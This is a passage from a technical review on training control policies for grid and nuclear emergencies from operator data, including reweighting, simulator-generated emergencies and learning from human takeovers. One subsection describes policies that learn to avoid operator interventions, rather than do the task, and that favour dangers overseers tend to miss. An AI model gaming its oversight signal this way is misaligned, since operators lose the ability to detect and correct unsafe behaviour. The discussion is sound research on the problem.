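People can handle emergencies they have never experienced, so perhaps a sufficiently capable model could too. Liu and Feng consider this one way to overcome the curse of rarity. They note that people learn to drive in less than 100 hours and suggest that models with broad knowledge and reasoning ability could make up for missing data. Such models have improved greatly since the paper appeared.

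The argument is most convincing for new combinations. A model that has learned how power flows on many grids can predict that splitting the substation will fail when B and C are both out, even if that combination wasn't in its training data. It could use the same knowledge to estimate what happens to line A at 130%.

There is some evidence that network size and pretraining help. Codevilla and colleagues found that larger networks reacted better to traffic. They also found that pretraining on ordinary photographs made results depend less on the random seed, mainly in empty streets. Their measure of variation between training runs fell from 23% to 4% there, but only from 42% to 38% in dense traffic.

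Pretraining did not solve the problem of rare tasks in the robot study. The simulated robot's model had already learned from 90 other tasks in the same environment. Zhu and colleagues also tested a physical robot, using a model pretrained on a large collection of real robot data and given 4 to 20 demonstrations of each of six tasks. It succeeded in 39.1% of runs. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) reviews newer driving systems, many of which build on large pretrained models, and warns that better accuracy on recorded data doesn't necessarily make them safer when they are in control.

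Much larger models might still do better. The two planners that Seyam and colleagues tested have fewer than 100 million parameters each, which is tiny by current standards.

But some of the difficulty comes from limited evidence. After the voltage drop, the evidence supports only a 1% probability of an emergency, and a larger model with the same evidence should reach the same number. A larger model might find more evidence in its input. A second, independent sign that is also 100 times more likely in an emergency would raise the probability to about 50%. If the decisive fact was in a telephone call that nobody logged, however, more pretraining won't recover it.

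The training objective matters too. A model may encode the fact that line C can't carry the extra power, but behaviour cloning trains it to predict what dispatchers usually do, and they usually split the substation. DiffusionDrive collided with vehicles it had detected, which shows that having the relevant information isn't enough. A large model that reasons about consequences before acting might avoid this, but it would then rely on more than imitation, and its predictions would need checking like those of any other simulator.

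Pretraining therefore seems most likely to help with rare states and new combinations, and least likely to help when the right action depends on local facts, such as a breaker that sticks. None of these studies tested a large pretrained model on control-room emergencies, so it is unknown how much pretraining would help there.

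## How can emergency examples be obtained or given more weight?

The easiest way to address a shortage of emergency examples is to give the few in the archive more weight during training. This needs no new data, but it can't teach the model a response that isn't in the archive.

### Making two emergencies count for more

*Oversampling* shows the rare examples to the model more often. *Class weights* multiply their contribution to the loss:

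L = −(1/M) · Σ wⱼ log π(aⱼ | sⱼ)

where wⱼ is the weight of pair j. In theory the two methods are equivalent, as Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, point out.

Suppose a ten-week archive has 20,000 decisions, two of which are emergencies. Weighting each emergency at 5,000 and each routine decision at about 0.5 gives the emergencies half of the total weight.

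Parekh and colleagues show why this might help. If a behaviour makes up a share ρ of the data, an average loss of L guarantees only that the loss on that behaviour is at most L/ρ. An average loss of 0.001 therefore allows a loss of 10 on the emergencies, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.00005 for the right action. With the new weights, the same average loss guarantees a loss of at most 0.002 on the emergencies, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.998.

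They also tested the effect of imbalance on a simulated robot arm that picks up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. They cut the demonstrations for one position from 21 to 9 and raised the other two to 27 each, keeping the total at 63. Success at the position with fewer demonstrations fell significantly in all three cases. Giving the positions equal weight raised success, so the drop came partly from that position's small share of the data, not only from having fewer examples. This imbalance was only 3 to 1, whereas in the archive it is about 10,000 to 1.

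Giving emergency examples more weight can help only if the model can distinguish emergency behaviour from routine behaviour. Suppose operators open a coolant valve by 2 percentage points per degree of overheating in routine states, which are 95% of the data, and by 10 points per degree in emergencies. Parekh and colleagues prove that a simple linear policy learns the average of the two responses, weighted by their shares of the data, which here is 2.4 points per degree. Weighting the two behaviours equally would raise the response to 6, which is too strong for routine states and still too weak for emergencies.

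A designer can also weight examples by the consequences of an error. Ciftci and colleagues improved performance on several robot tasks by weighting states by their criticality, and they also used the criticality scores to shrink the data set. Training on a quarter of the states, sampled to favour critical ones, gave an average success rate of 54.0%, compared with 48.5% for ordinary training on all of them. The weights didn't help with peg insertion, apparently because the cloned policy was already accurate in the critical states.

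### Memorised examples and false alarms

A network trained thousands of times on the same two emergencies can lower its loss by memorising them. It might learn the time of day or a generator that happened to be out of service, and then fail to recognise a third emergency on another day. *Adjusting Logit in Gaussian Form for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2023) warns that large weights can cause such overfitting and also give too much influence to mislabelled examples. If one of the two emergencies was actually a breaker test, that error would carry a quarter of the total weight. In Zhu and colleagues' robot experiment, oversampling the rare demonstrations made little difference.

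Adaptive weights probably wouldn't solve this. Parekh and colleagues analyse methods that raise a behaviour's weight while its training loss is above a reference value. These methods are useful when some behaviours are harder to learn than others. But once a network has memorised two emergencies, its loss on them is close to zero, so these methods would lower their weight.

Extra weight also raises the number of false alarms. Let p be the true probability that a state calls for the emergency action, and suppose that emergency examples count w times as much as routine ones. The probability that the model learns is then

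p′ = w·p / (w·p + 1 − p)

With the weights above, w is about 10,000. The voltage drop from the previous section indicates an emergency only 1% of the time, but the model would assign a 99% probability to disconnecting customers after it. Even in an average state, where p is 0.01%, the model would assign that action a 50% probability. If the voltage drop occurs in every emergency and in 1% of other states, a model that acts on every drop will raise about 200 false alarms in ten weeks that contain two real emergencies.

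The weight w should be based on the harm each kind of error does, not on the number of examples. Under the formula, a model that acts when p′ exceeds 0.5 is acting when p exceeds 1/(1 + w). This equals the harm-based threshold F/(M + F) if w is M/F, the harm of a missed emergency divided by the harm of a false alarm. If a blackout is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless disconnection, w should be 1,000. The model would then give disconnection a probability of 91% after the voltage drop and 9% in an average state.

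*Logit adjustment*, which Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment*, analysed, can make a similar correction after ordinary training. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) gives the formula. From the model's raw score for each action, one subtracts the logarithm of that action's share of the training data:

z′ₐ = zₐ − log P_train(a)

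An action with a share of 0.0001 gains 9.2 points, while "do nothing" gains almost none. After the voltage drop, this raises the probability of disconnecting customers from 1% to 99%, the same result as weighting by 10,000. According to *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, logit adjustment minimises the average error per class, so it treats every class as equally important. Replacing 9.2 with log(M/F), which is 6.9 in the example, would take the costs into account instead.

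This adjustment is probably the better starting point for a control room. Engineers can change the offset without retraining the model, and no example is repeated thousands of times. But it relies on the model's small probabilities being roughly right. If the model gives disconnection the same tiny probability in every state, the adjustment raises that probability in every state, not just in emergencies.

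Combining resampling with logit adjustment can overcorrect. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested the combination on a set of images whose most common category had 100 times as many examples as the rarest. Logit adjustment alone gave 62.4% accuracy on common categories and 47.2% overall. Adding resampling lowered these figures to 48.7% and 45.0%.

### Emergencies that crews rehearse

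Nuclear plants already produce new examples of emergencies on simulators. A full-scope training simulator reproduces the layout and behaviour of a particular plant's main control room. *The evolution of the Human Systems and Simulation Laboratory* (Hall, Joe and colleagues, 2022) traces the wide use of these simulators to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Despite alarms, the operators there did not realise that the reactor was losing coolant, and about 40% of the fuel melted. US regulators then required on-site simulators and made rehearsing emergencies a standard part of training.

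These rehearsals solve some of the problems with ordinary archives. The simulator's log records the fault the instructor introduced, so the cause of the emergency is known. It also records the alarms, the plant's measurements and every manipulation, while video captures what the operators told each other. Because several crews face the same fault, researchers can measure how often competent operators disagree.

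*Investigation of Human Performance in Diagnosing Unexpected Events at Nuclear Power Plants* (Jung, 2024) analysed 105 such records from 12 crews. After a reactor trip, a crew checks the plant's safety functions and then follows a flowchart to identify the event. The average time this took ranged from 320 seconds for a loss of all feedwater to 625 seconds for an excessive steam demand.

| Event | Records | Misdiagnoses | Late diagnoses |
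|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of coolant | 49 | 6 | 2 |
| Steam generator tube rupture | 31 | 3 | 1 |
| Excessive steam demand, with a failed safety system | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Loss of all feedwater | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Station blackout | 11 | 0 | 0 |

For a plant that may never have had any of these events, 105 records are a large gain, but they are still few for training a network. The effective sample is even smaller because each crew contributed about nine records. The event with the highest error rate has only four records, the fewest of any event, and three of them contain a diagnosis error, so a clone trained on them could easily learn the wrong diagnosis. In the late cases, the simulation stopped or an instructor stepped in, so anything recorded after that point does not show the crew's unaided response.

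The sessions also differ from real operation because they were part of an official training programme, and the crews presumably knew that something would go wrong. A crew on an ordinary night shift has to notice the problem first, and its mistakes have real consequences. Stress could well make the crew act more slowly or make worse decisions than it would on the simulator. Calmer demonstrations may be an advantage for training a model, provided that the same actions would also work in the real plant.

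Emergencies are also far too common in these records, but this problem is easier to correct. If half of the training examples come from emergencies, the model will estimate a 99% probability of an emergency after the voltage drop, when the real probability is 1%. Logit adjustment can correct this by adding log(P_real/P_train) to each action's score, which lowers the scores of emergency actions.

Much more data of this kind probably exists than researchers have been able to use. Hall and colleagues cite a 1992 survey which found that on-site simulators ran for an average of 2,000 hours a year, leaving little time for research. Park, Boring and colleagues (2022), in *A framework to collect human reliability analysis data for nuclear power plants*, add that full-scope studies are expensive and depend on power companies agreeing to release data. They therefore tested a cheaper, simplified simulator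 that runs on a laptop with 20 professional operators and 20 nuclear engineering students.

The students were a reasonable substitute for operators in some respects. *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2022), which gives more results from the experiment, reports 9 errors per 1,000 tasks for the students and 6 for the operators. But the students' error rate rose with their workload, while the operators' error rate showed no clear link to workload. That makes students a doubtful source of demonstrations for the hardest emergencies. The simplified simulator also can't record diagnosis as a separate task, and Jung's crews made their errors in diagnosis.

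These studies collected their data for risk assessments, to estimate how likely people are to make mistakes. HUNTER, for example, is software that simulates operators' errors and timing. None of the studies trained a policy to control a plant from the crews' actions, so how well such a policy would work is unknown.

### Pushing the expert towards danger

An instructor who introduces a fault chooses the crew's emergency in advance. Adding random noise to the expert's actions, a method Zhang and colleagues analysed, instead produces examples of the expert recovering from small errors like those the learned policy might make. DART, an early version of this method that Laskey and colleagues introduced in 2017, sets the amount of noise according to how much the learned policy's actions differ from the expert's.

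Random noise rarely leads to the most dangerous states. Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-GIL*, therefore choose the disturbance that pushes the system towards failure. Let l(x) measure how far state x is from failure, with zero or less meaning that the system has failed. From a model of the system, they compute V(x), the smallest value that l will reach from x onwards under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance of a given size. If V is zero or less, no control can guarantee a recovery against that disturbance. Data collection then goes as follows:

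1. At each time step, draw a random limit on the size of the disturbance, between zero and a chosen maximum.
2. Find the disturbance within that limit that lowers V the fastest.
3. Add it to the expert's action and apply the result to the system.
4. Record the state together with the action the expert intended, without the disturbance.

Ordinary behaviour cloning on the recorded pairs follows.

Suppose the level in a tank must stay below 10 metres. At 8.5 metres, an operator sets the level to fall by 0.2 metres an hour, but the disturbance adds 0.5, so the level rises by 0.3 metres an hour. Three hours later it is at 9.4 metres, and the operator now sets it to fall by 1 metre an hour. That level and the operator's response form a training pair that a normal day would never have produced. Random noise would push the level down as often as up, so the tank would seldom get that full.

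Ciftci and colleagues tested SAFE-GIL on a simulated wheeled robot, a simulated aircraft steering along a runway by camera, and a real miniature quadrotor that a person flew with a game controller. In the quadrotor test, the ordinary clone crashed in 11 of 20 flights and the SAFE-GIL clone in none. Two of the four obstacle layouts were new to both clones. This is a large difference from a small test. The quadrotor test is the most relevant of the three here because its expert was human.

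In the robot simulation, neither random noise nor DART made the clone safer. Stronger disturbances in SAFE-GIL lowered the collision rate from 19% at the weakest setting to 7% at the strongest, but successful runs scored about 6% worse on the cost function. The aircraft left the runway in 66% of runs at the weakest setting and 11% at the strongest, but the safe runs followed the centreline less closely. The method moves training data from normal operation to dangerous states, so some loss of routine performance is expected. Ciftci and colleagues found the best balance with disturbances of about 20% to 30% of the control range. Much stronger disturbances can push the system into states that even the expert can't recover from.

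The SAFE-GIL paper also compares its method with a filter that overrides an ordinary clone near danger. When given the aircraft's exact position, the filter kept it on the runway, but the clone then couldn't return to the centreline because its training data contained no such recovery. On the quadrotor, the filtered clone still crashed in 40% of flights in one layout. The filter's model did not include the delay between a command and the quadrotor's response.

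SAFE-GIL's main practical limit is that calculating V requires equations for the system and becomes infeasible beyond about five or six state variables, while a power grid has thousands. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) replaces the calculation with trial and error in a simulator. The method simulates several hundred possible sequences of actions, finds those that stay farthest from failure, and pushes in the opposite direction. Instead of equations, it needs a simulator that can be run many times, which grid and plant companies usually have.

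The new version worked on a four-legged robot, a simulated racing car and another miniature quadrotor. On a track the car hadn't seen, the clone drove an average of 68 metres before crashing or finishing, compared with 26 metres for ordinary cloning and 49 metres for the better type of random noise. Random noise helped the car but not the four-legged robot. The real quadrotor completed 9 of 12 flights with the new version and 3 with an ordinary clone.

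One of the ordinary quadrotor clone's failures involved a data shortage similar to the shortage of emergency examples in a control room. The clone correctly backed away from an obstacle, then kept flying backwards even when a clear path opened. Its training data contained very few states in which the quadrotor was moving backwards, so it had hardly any examples of what to do after retreating. The disturbed demonstrations contained many more such states.

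The 2026 criticality scores come from an adversary that disturbs the clone instead of the expert. The adversary needed only 50 practice runs on one real robot task and 150 on another. Ciftci and colleagues suggest using the scores to decide where to collect new demonstrations, which would combine the strengths of both approaches.

All the tests of disturbed demonstrations involve vehicles and mobile robots. The method would need some changes for control room simulators, because it disturbs only the expert's actions and so doesn't cover a line failure or a stuck valve. On a simulated grid, one could instead disconnect the line whose loss leaves the smallest safety margin and record how a dispatcher responds. De Jong and colleagues' opponent disconnected lines at random, so it would have produced such cases only by chance.

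### Help from an automatic safety system

Disturbing the expert is useful only if the expert can recover, because there is little to copy if nearly every attempt fails. *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019) addresses this by sharing control between a person and an automatic safety system that has no information about the person's goal. The system takes over when the craft comes too close to an obstacle. Otherwise, it blocks any command from the person that points away from the one it would have issued and lets the rest through.

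Twenty participants flew a simulated lunar lander in open space, past moving obstacles and through a narrow gap. They succeeded in 96.0% of attempts with help and 38.5% without it. Practice with help may also have improved their own skill. In the narrow gap, participants who had not yet practised with help never succeeded alone, while those who had did so in 18% of attempts. The gains in the two easier settings were too small to rule out chance.

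The help also changed what people demonstrated. With it, successful flights in open space took 27 seconds on average instead of 15.5 and crossed the finish line at about a third of the speed. A clone trained on these flights would learn the slower style. It might also depend on the help, since the clone couldn't avoid the obstacles in the narrow gap by itself. It could reproduce the flights safely with the safety system running, but Broad and colleagues show only successful examples and give no success rate.

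For emergency data, the main drawback is that the safety system performs the most critical recoveries. The person shows how to work close to danger, but not what to do once the danger is acute. A log should therefore record who chose each action, so that developers can decide whether the model should copy the person, the safety system or both. (When a person takes over from a learned policy, the roles are reversed and the recovery is the human's.)

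Because a training simulator already prevents real accidents, shared control would add the most there when people fail too early to show anything useful. Most participants failed on the hardest fault in the formaldehyde plant simulation. A system that kept the reactor from overheating might have let them demonstrate the later steps, but those demonstrations would be valid only for a plant with the same protection.

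### Generated emergencies need correct actions

With a simulator, one can create emergencies rather than wait for them to occur. For the city with three supply lines, one could remove line B from every recorded day of high demand to obtain hundreds of states in which the usual substation split would cause a blackout. On the 118-substation test grid, one could generate all 17,205 pairs of line failures. Even a small set may be useful, since Seyam and colleagues needed only 50 artificial scenes to roughly halve their driving models' collisions.

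The simulator supplies only the state, but a training pair also needs an action. Copying the action from the original day would train the model to repeat the mistake that the example is meant to correct. The correct action has to come from an expert, a written procedure or a solver.

An expert is the most direct source of emergency examples and can try several actions in the simulator before choosing one. But at five minutes per state, labelling all 17,205 pairs would take more than 1,400 hours. The chosen action may also differ from what the expert would do under pressure, which is an improvement if the aim is to find a good action but a drawback if the aim is to predict human behaviour.

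Procedures take less effort to apply, but most assume a particular event. Nuclear plants partly address this with functional recovery procedures. Crews in Jung's study were instructed to switch to one if they could not identify the event or found several at once. These procedures are meant to restore basic safety functions, so they can probably supply a reasonable action even for some combinations of events that nobody foresaw.

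A solver can label thousands of states without tiring, but its labels don't account for anything missing from its model, such as the worn breaker that dispatchers avoid. A program that performs well in normal conditions may also give poor answers in unusual ones. Qiu and colleagues found this with the racing car, where the expert was a script that steered towards the nearest waypoint. Its labels were sensible near the intended path but unreliable and too aggressive in the states that the clone reached. When those labels were added to the training data, the clone performed worse than one trained by ordinary cloning.

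Simulating the operators' usual action in every generated state first would limit the work. If the substation split works, the state adds little that the archive doesn't already contain. If it fails, a solver can look for alternatives, and a simulation can test whether they work over the next hour as well as the next five minutes. Experts would then review only the cases in which the solver finds no good action or proposes one that contradicts a procedure. When every available action causes some harm, they should label the least harmful one instead of leaving the state out, as Hassouna and colleagues did.

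## What can be learned when an operator takes over from the model?

Generating emergencies for training requires guessing which states the learned policy will reach. Alternatively, one can run the policy, see which states it reaches, and have an operator show what to do in them.

### Labelling the states the policy reaches

The basic version of this idea is dataset aggregation, or DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced. It works as follows:

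1. Train a policy on the operators' records.
2. Let the policy run the system and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert say, for each of those states, what they would have done.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

Suppose the first policy relieves line A too slowly, so the line often reaches 108% of its limit. Dispatchers seldom let that happen, so their records contain few examples of it. After one round of DAgger, the training set has many such states, each labeled with the action a dispatcher would take.

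This addresses the cause of the T²ε bound, in which the error rate ε covered only states the expert reaches. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, give a short general version of the argument. Each round's policy has some error rate on the states it reached itself. Averaged over N rounds, this is at most ε_N + γ_N. Here ε_N is the error of the best single policy on all the collected data, and γ_N is how much worse the sequence of policies did than that one. At least one policy in the sequence must be no worse than the average. If a wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards, then for that policy

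extra cost ≤ u · T · (ε_N + γ_N)

The bound now grows with T instead of T², but only under three conditions. First, mistakes must be recoverable, because otherwise u grows with T. Second, some policy of the chosen kind must be able to match the expert on all these states, including the unusual ones. If dispatchers act on phone calls that the state doesn't include, ε_N stays large no matter how many rounds there are. Third, γ_N must shrink with more rounds, which the theory guarantees for some simple losses but not for neural networks in general.

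For a power grid or a reactor, the first problem is step 2, because the policy has to make its mistakes before anyone can label the results. No one would let line A reach 108% on a live grid just to get a dispatcher's label.

Step 3 is awkward too, because the expert's answers don't take effect while the policy is running. Spencer and colleagues point out that experts who never experience the consequences of their answers respond late and overcorrect. A dispatcher might ask for 50 MW less from a generator, see the line's loading still rising because the policy did something else, and ask for 80 MW and then 120 MW. The 120 MW request is a poor example for the policy to learn from. Labeling also takes many hours. A hundred simulated eight-hour shifts at five-minute steps contain 9,600 states, or 160 hours of work at one minute each, and every round needs a new set.

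A program doesn't have these problems, so DAgger is much easier to use when the expert is an optimiser, as in the reactor study by Beja-Battais and colleagues.

### Letting the operator decide when to step in

In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), which Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, a person watches the policy run, takes control when they judge its behaviour unacceptable, brings the system back to a good state and then returns control. Only the steps under human control go into the training set. The person's actions now take effect, and the system spends much less time in danger.

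But HG-DAgger discards the data from before the takeover. Spencer and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a small example, which can be adapted to a power grid. Suppose that at 8:00 the policy can split substation X or leave it alone. If it splits X, a line overloads by 9:00 and the dispatcher takes over to fix it. The training set then contains only the fix. A new policy can copy the fix with zero training error and still cause the overload every morning by splitting X.

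Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), also uses the timing of the takeover. (The same group first proposed it in 2020, in *Learning from Interventions*.) Suppose the policy has been in control since 9:00, a dispatcher takes over at 10:00, and the designer assumes that trouble begins 15 minutes before a takeover. The steps up to 9:40 count as good enough, because the dispatcher let them pass. The steps at 9:45, 9:50 and 9:55 count as bad. The dispatcher's own actions from 10:00 are demonstrations. EIL learns a score Q(s,a), where lower is better, that should satisfy

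- Q(s,a) ≤ B for the good-enough steps
- Q(s,a) > B for the bad steps
- Q(s,a) < Q(s,a′) for each action a that the dispatcher took and every alternative a′

where B is a fixed threshold. The loss grows with the size of each violation, and the policy takes the action with the lowest score. The method therefore penalises what led to the takeover, as long as it falls inside the designer's window. A 15-minute window would miss the split at 8:00.

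Spencer and colleagues tested this with a person supervising a real one-tenth-scale car on a sharp right turn. Plain behaviour cloning still hadn't learned to avoid collisions after 1,680 steps of human driving. EIL learned to avoid them with 311 human steps and HG-DAgger with only 223, but the HG-DAgger car weaved. On their measure of jerkiness, the person's steering scored 0.0114, EIL's 0.0135 and HG-DAgger's 0.0217. HG-DAgger probably steered less smoothly because its data consisted largely of sudden rescues.

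In simulations that varied how readily the expert stepped in, the policy learned nothing from an expert who almost never took over. An expert who took over at the slightest fault kept it from reaching the states it needed to learn about. Inconsistent judgments of similar states also limited how well the policy could perform. In a control room, one dispatcher may tolerate a state that makes a colleague take over, so pooling their takeovers would produce contradictory labels unless the model's input includes who was on duty.

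EIL treats every unchallenged step as equally good. Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, instead model why a person steps in. Suppose a household robot is moving quickly towards a jar on the edge of a worktop. People are more likely to intervene if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because more is at stake. In simplified form, their model gives the probability of a takeover as

P(takeover) = Φ(g − c)

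where g is how much better the person's own action would be than what they expect the robot to do, c is the effort of taking over, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With g = 2 and c = 1, the probability is 84%. For a busy person with c = 3, it drops to 16%, so that person's silence is much weaker evidence that all is well. Training adjusts the policy so that the model explains both the takeovers and their absence. With simulated people, MILE matched its expert's success rate within ten rounds of training on robot-arm tasks.

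### Going back before going forward

What the person does after taking over also determines what the model can learn. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) required people who took over a two-armed robot to first bring it back to a familiar state and then complete the current step of the task. The run then ended, so that the data for later steps wouldn't come from states that the person and the policy had produced together.

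Without the first rule, people mostly continued the task without first returning to a familiar state. Their data contained three to ten times as much correction as recovery, compared with one to two times as much under the rule. Returning to a familiar state is usually easier to learn than finishing a task from an unfamiliar one, and it gives the policy another try. With three independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%.

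The experiments used human operators and physical robots. After training on five hours of data, the robot hung a shirt on a hanger in 78.3% of trials. An earlier system had reached 75.0% with about 89 hours of ordinary demonstrations, and another had reached about 64% with 116 hours. The set-ups were similar but not identical, so the comparison is inexact. Hu and colleagues also ran HG-DAgger on their own robots, and their method consistently outperformed it.

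For a grid, the equivalent would be to restore a familiar configuration before looking for a new remedy. This makes sense when a bad substation split caused the problem and reversing it still helps. After a line has tripped, however, the operator may be unable to reach a familiar state, and can't try again after a blackout. The other rule also needs adapting because nobody can end a shift after each takeover, but a designer could leave the rest of the shift out of the training set.

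### Takeovers that come early or late

People could step in sooner if they saw where the policy was heading. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (PPL), Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) show the supervisor of a simulated car the car's predicted path over the next ten steps, or one second, if it continues its current action. The supervisor takes over if the path ends in a crash.

PPL then uses the prediction a second time. It assumes that the person's action is better than the policy's in the current state and also in the first few predicted states, which the car never reached because the person stepped in. For each of these states, training adds the loss

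−log σ(β · [log π(a⁺|s) − log π(a⁻|s)])

where a⁺ is the person's action, a⁻ is the policy's, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls as the policy comes to favour a⁺ over a⁻. One takeover can therefore provide training examples for several dangerous states without the car having to enter them.

The table gives results with a real person supervising. Each method had 10,000 steps of driving in total, and the success rates are for new roads without supervision.

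| Method | Steps under human control | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% |
| PVP, which learns to value human actions above the policy's | 4,900 | 46% |
| Thrifty-DAgger, which requests help when uncertain | 3,200 | 45% |
| IWR, which gives takeovers extra weight | 5,200 | 23% |
| EIL | 6,900 | 1% |

The person succeeded in 95% of runs. Behaviour cloning on 20,000 steps of human driving never succeeded at all.

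PPL's assumption becomes less accurate further into the future. Performance peaked when Cai and colleagues extended each correction to four predicted steps, and eventually declined with more, because the person would have acted differently in those later steps. Grid operators already have simulators that could supply such predictions. But a dispatcher's choice at 10:00 may be wrong for the grid predicted at 10:30, so it would be safer to check each extended correction in the simulator before using it as a label.

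Operators often take over late. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) observed in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that people supervising a simulated car sometimes reacted too slowly, and sometimes saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would recover. If a person takes over just before a vehicle hits a tree, the policy learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the road.

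In tests with a simulated expert and a simulated humanoid robot, HG-DAgger earned less reward when the expert took over later. With data sets of equal size, its average reward was 4,165 for short delays, 3,714 for medium ones and 3,343 for long ones.

One method has the person rate afterwards how late each takeover was, from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent the crash). The method then compares stretches of driving. A stretch that ended in a level 3 takeover was presumably worse than any stretch that a person let pass while supervising at level 3 or a stricter level. From many such comparisons, the method learns a cost for each action in each state, so nobody has to identify which of the last 30 steps was the mistake. It trains the policy to keep this cost low everywhere and to copy the person where the person was in control.

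With human supervisors, this reduced the share of runs in which the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side:

| Method | Motorway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| EIL | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| Learning from delayed takeovers | 34% | 24% | 40% |

The improvement is large only on the motorway, where Zhu and colleagues collected over 2,200 takeovers. Replacing the person's own rating with the level of strictness the experimenters had asked for raised the motorway figure to 58%.

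EIL did badly in most of these driving tests, although it had worked well on the small car. It depends on choosing the right window before a takeover and on treating everything outside that window as safe. Spencer and colleagues had trained their supervisor to take over consistently, and less regular supervision breaks the assumption. (Researchers also have less reason to tune a rival method carefully than their own.)

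### When the model requests help

HG-DAgger, EIL and PPL all require someone to watch the whole time. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), the policy triggers the handover itself. The method, AIM, trains a second network to predict when an expert would object. The network's training target is −1 for the expert's actions and +1 for policy actions that clearly differ from them. Training also passes high scores back to earlier steps, so a request for help can come before the mistake. The expert watches one or two complete runs at the start, then only responds to requests.

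With 2,000 steps of expert attention, AIM drove successfully in 82% of test runs, almost as often as its expert (84%). HG-DAgger succeeded in 61% and Thrifty-DAgger in 58%. The budget counts the steps an expert spends watching as well as driving, which is fair if attention is the scarce resource, but it meant that HG-DAgger had only 2,000 steps of experience in all, while AIM had 7,700.

The expert was a program, however, so it could respond as soon as a request arrived. A dispatcher who was busy with other work must first find out what the grid looks like and what the policy has already tried. If the request comes ten minutes into an overload, about five minutes may be left before the line trips. AIM also learns when to request help mainly from states in which the expert has already acted. In an emergency unlike any of those, its score could be low even though the policy's action is wrong.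 An N-1 check would be a more dependable trigger, and the learned one could supplement it.

### Avoiding takeovers without doing the job

A policy trained only to avoid takeovers, on the assumption that they are a sign of bad behaviour, can fail at its task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated expert stopped a lunar lander whenever it came down too fast near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground and never landed.

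Many policies avoid takeovers, but only some of them do the task. If the operator takes over at every departure from the best action, only one policy avoids takeovers, but if the operator takes over only for the worst mistakes, the takeovers rule out very few policies.

Takeovers are a less reliable measure of a policy's safety when operators overlook some dangers. Suppose dispatchers notice 95% of overloads but only 30% of voltage problems, and take over whenever they notice one. A policy that causes ten overloads a month would trigger 9.5 takeovers on average, while one that causes 20 voltage problems would trigger six. Training a policy to minimise takeovers would favour the second, though it endangers the grid twice as often.

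Pronovost and colleagues propose staying close to a policy π₀ that already does part of the task, such as a behaviour clone. At each step, the policy receives

−φ(s,a) − ω · KL(π(s) ‖ π₀(s))

where φ is the probability of a takeover, KL measures how far the new policy departs from π₀, and ω sets the strength of the pull. With this objective, the lander learned to land. The method also coped with delayed takeovers, though all the experts were simulated.

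The remedy depends on what π₀ contains. A π₀ built from the takeover signal alone succeeded in nearly half of its runs, and further training barely changed that. A π₀ cloned from dispatchers' routine records would pull the policy away from odd ways of avoiding takeovers on ordinary days, but in an emergency it could pull the policy towards the usual action, which is the wrong one. Dangers that operators tend to miss are better measured directly, since a simulator can count voltage problems whether or not anyone took over.

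### How real people take over

The lander study and AIM used only simulated experts. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about such results. In that study, eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, in 24 runs.

Simulated experts often take over when the policy's latest action is much worse than the best one available. In data from real people, the latest action was nearly as good when they took over as when they didn't. People took over when the robot had made no progress for a while. Their corrections were also worse than ordinary human demonstrations, which is a problem for HG-DAgger because it copies every correction as if it were expert behaviour.

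Teegavarapu and colleagues then built a simulated person who is likely to take over when

V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ

where V estimates how well the task is going, k is the number of steps looked back and δ is a threshold. This simulated person ranked six learning methods in exactly the same order as real people did, and the alternatives they tried agreed less well. Six methods are few, and the researchers tuned k and δ on real takeovers, so a perfect match may be partly luck. Their own learning method uses takeovers to guide reinforcement learning instead of copying them outright, which requires a reward.

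If operators also wait for progress to stall before taking over, the model may have made its original mistake much earlier, and a short fixed window like EIL's would label the wrong steps as mistakes.

### Takeovers in a control room

None of these experiments took place in a control room, where the available remedies can depend on how early the operator takes over. A dispatcher can split a substation when a line is at 96% of its limit, but at 110%, with a few minutes left, disconnecting customers may be the only reliable measure. If dispatchers usually take over at 110%, the model will learn from their takeovers to disconnect customers rather than to split the substation earlier.

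Dispatchers could rate how late each takeover was, as in the driving study, perhaps during the reviews that follow an incident. A grid simulator could help by replaying the run with the substation split 5, 10 or 15 minutes earlier. This would show the last moment at which the split would have sufficed, and the grid's state at that moment could become a training example.

Silence is harder to interpret than in a driving experiment, because operators have other work. Suppose 2% of the policy's steps are unacceptable, and an attentive operator takes over in 90% of those and in no others. After a step without a takeover, the chance that it was unacceptable falls from 2% to

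0.02 × 0.1 / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98) ≈ 0.2%

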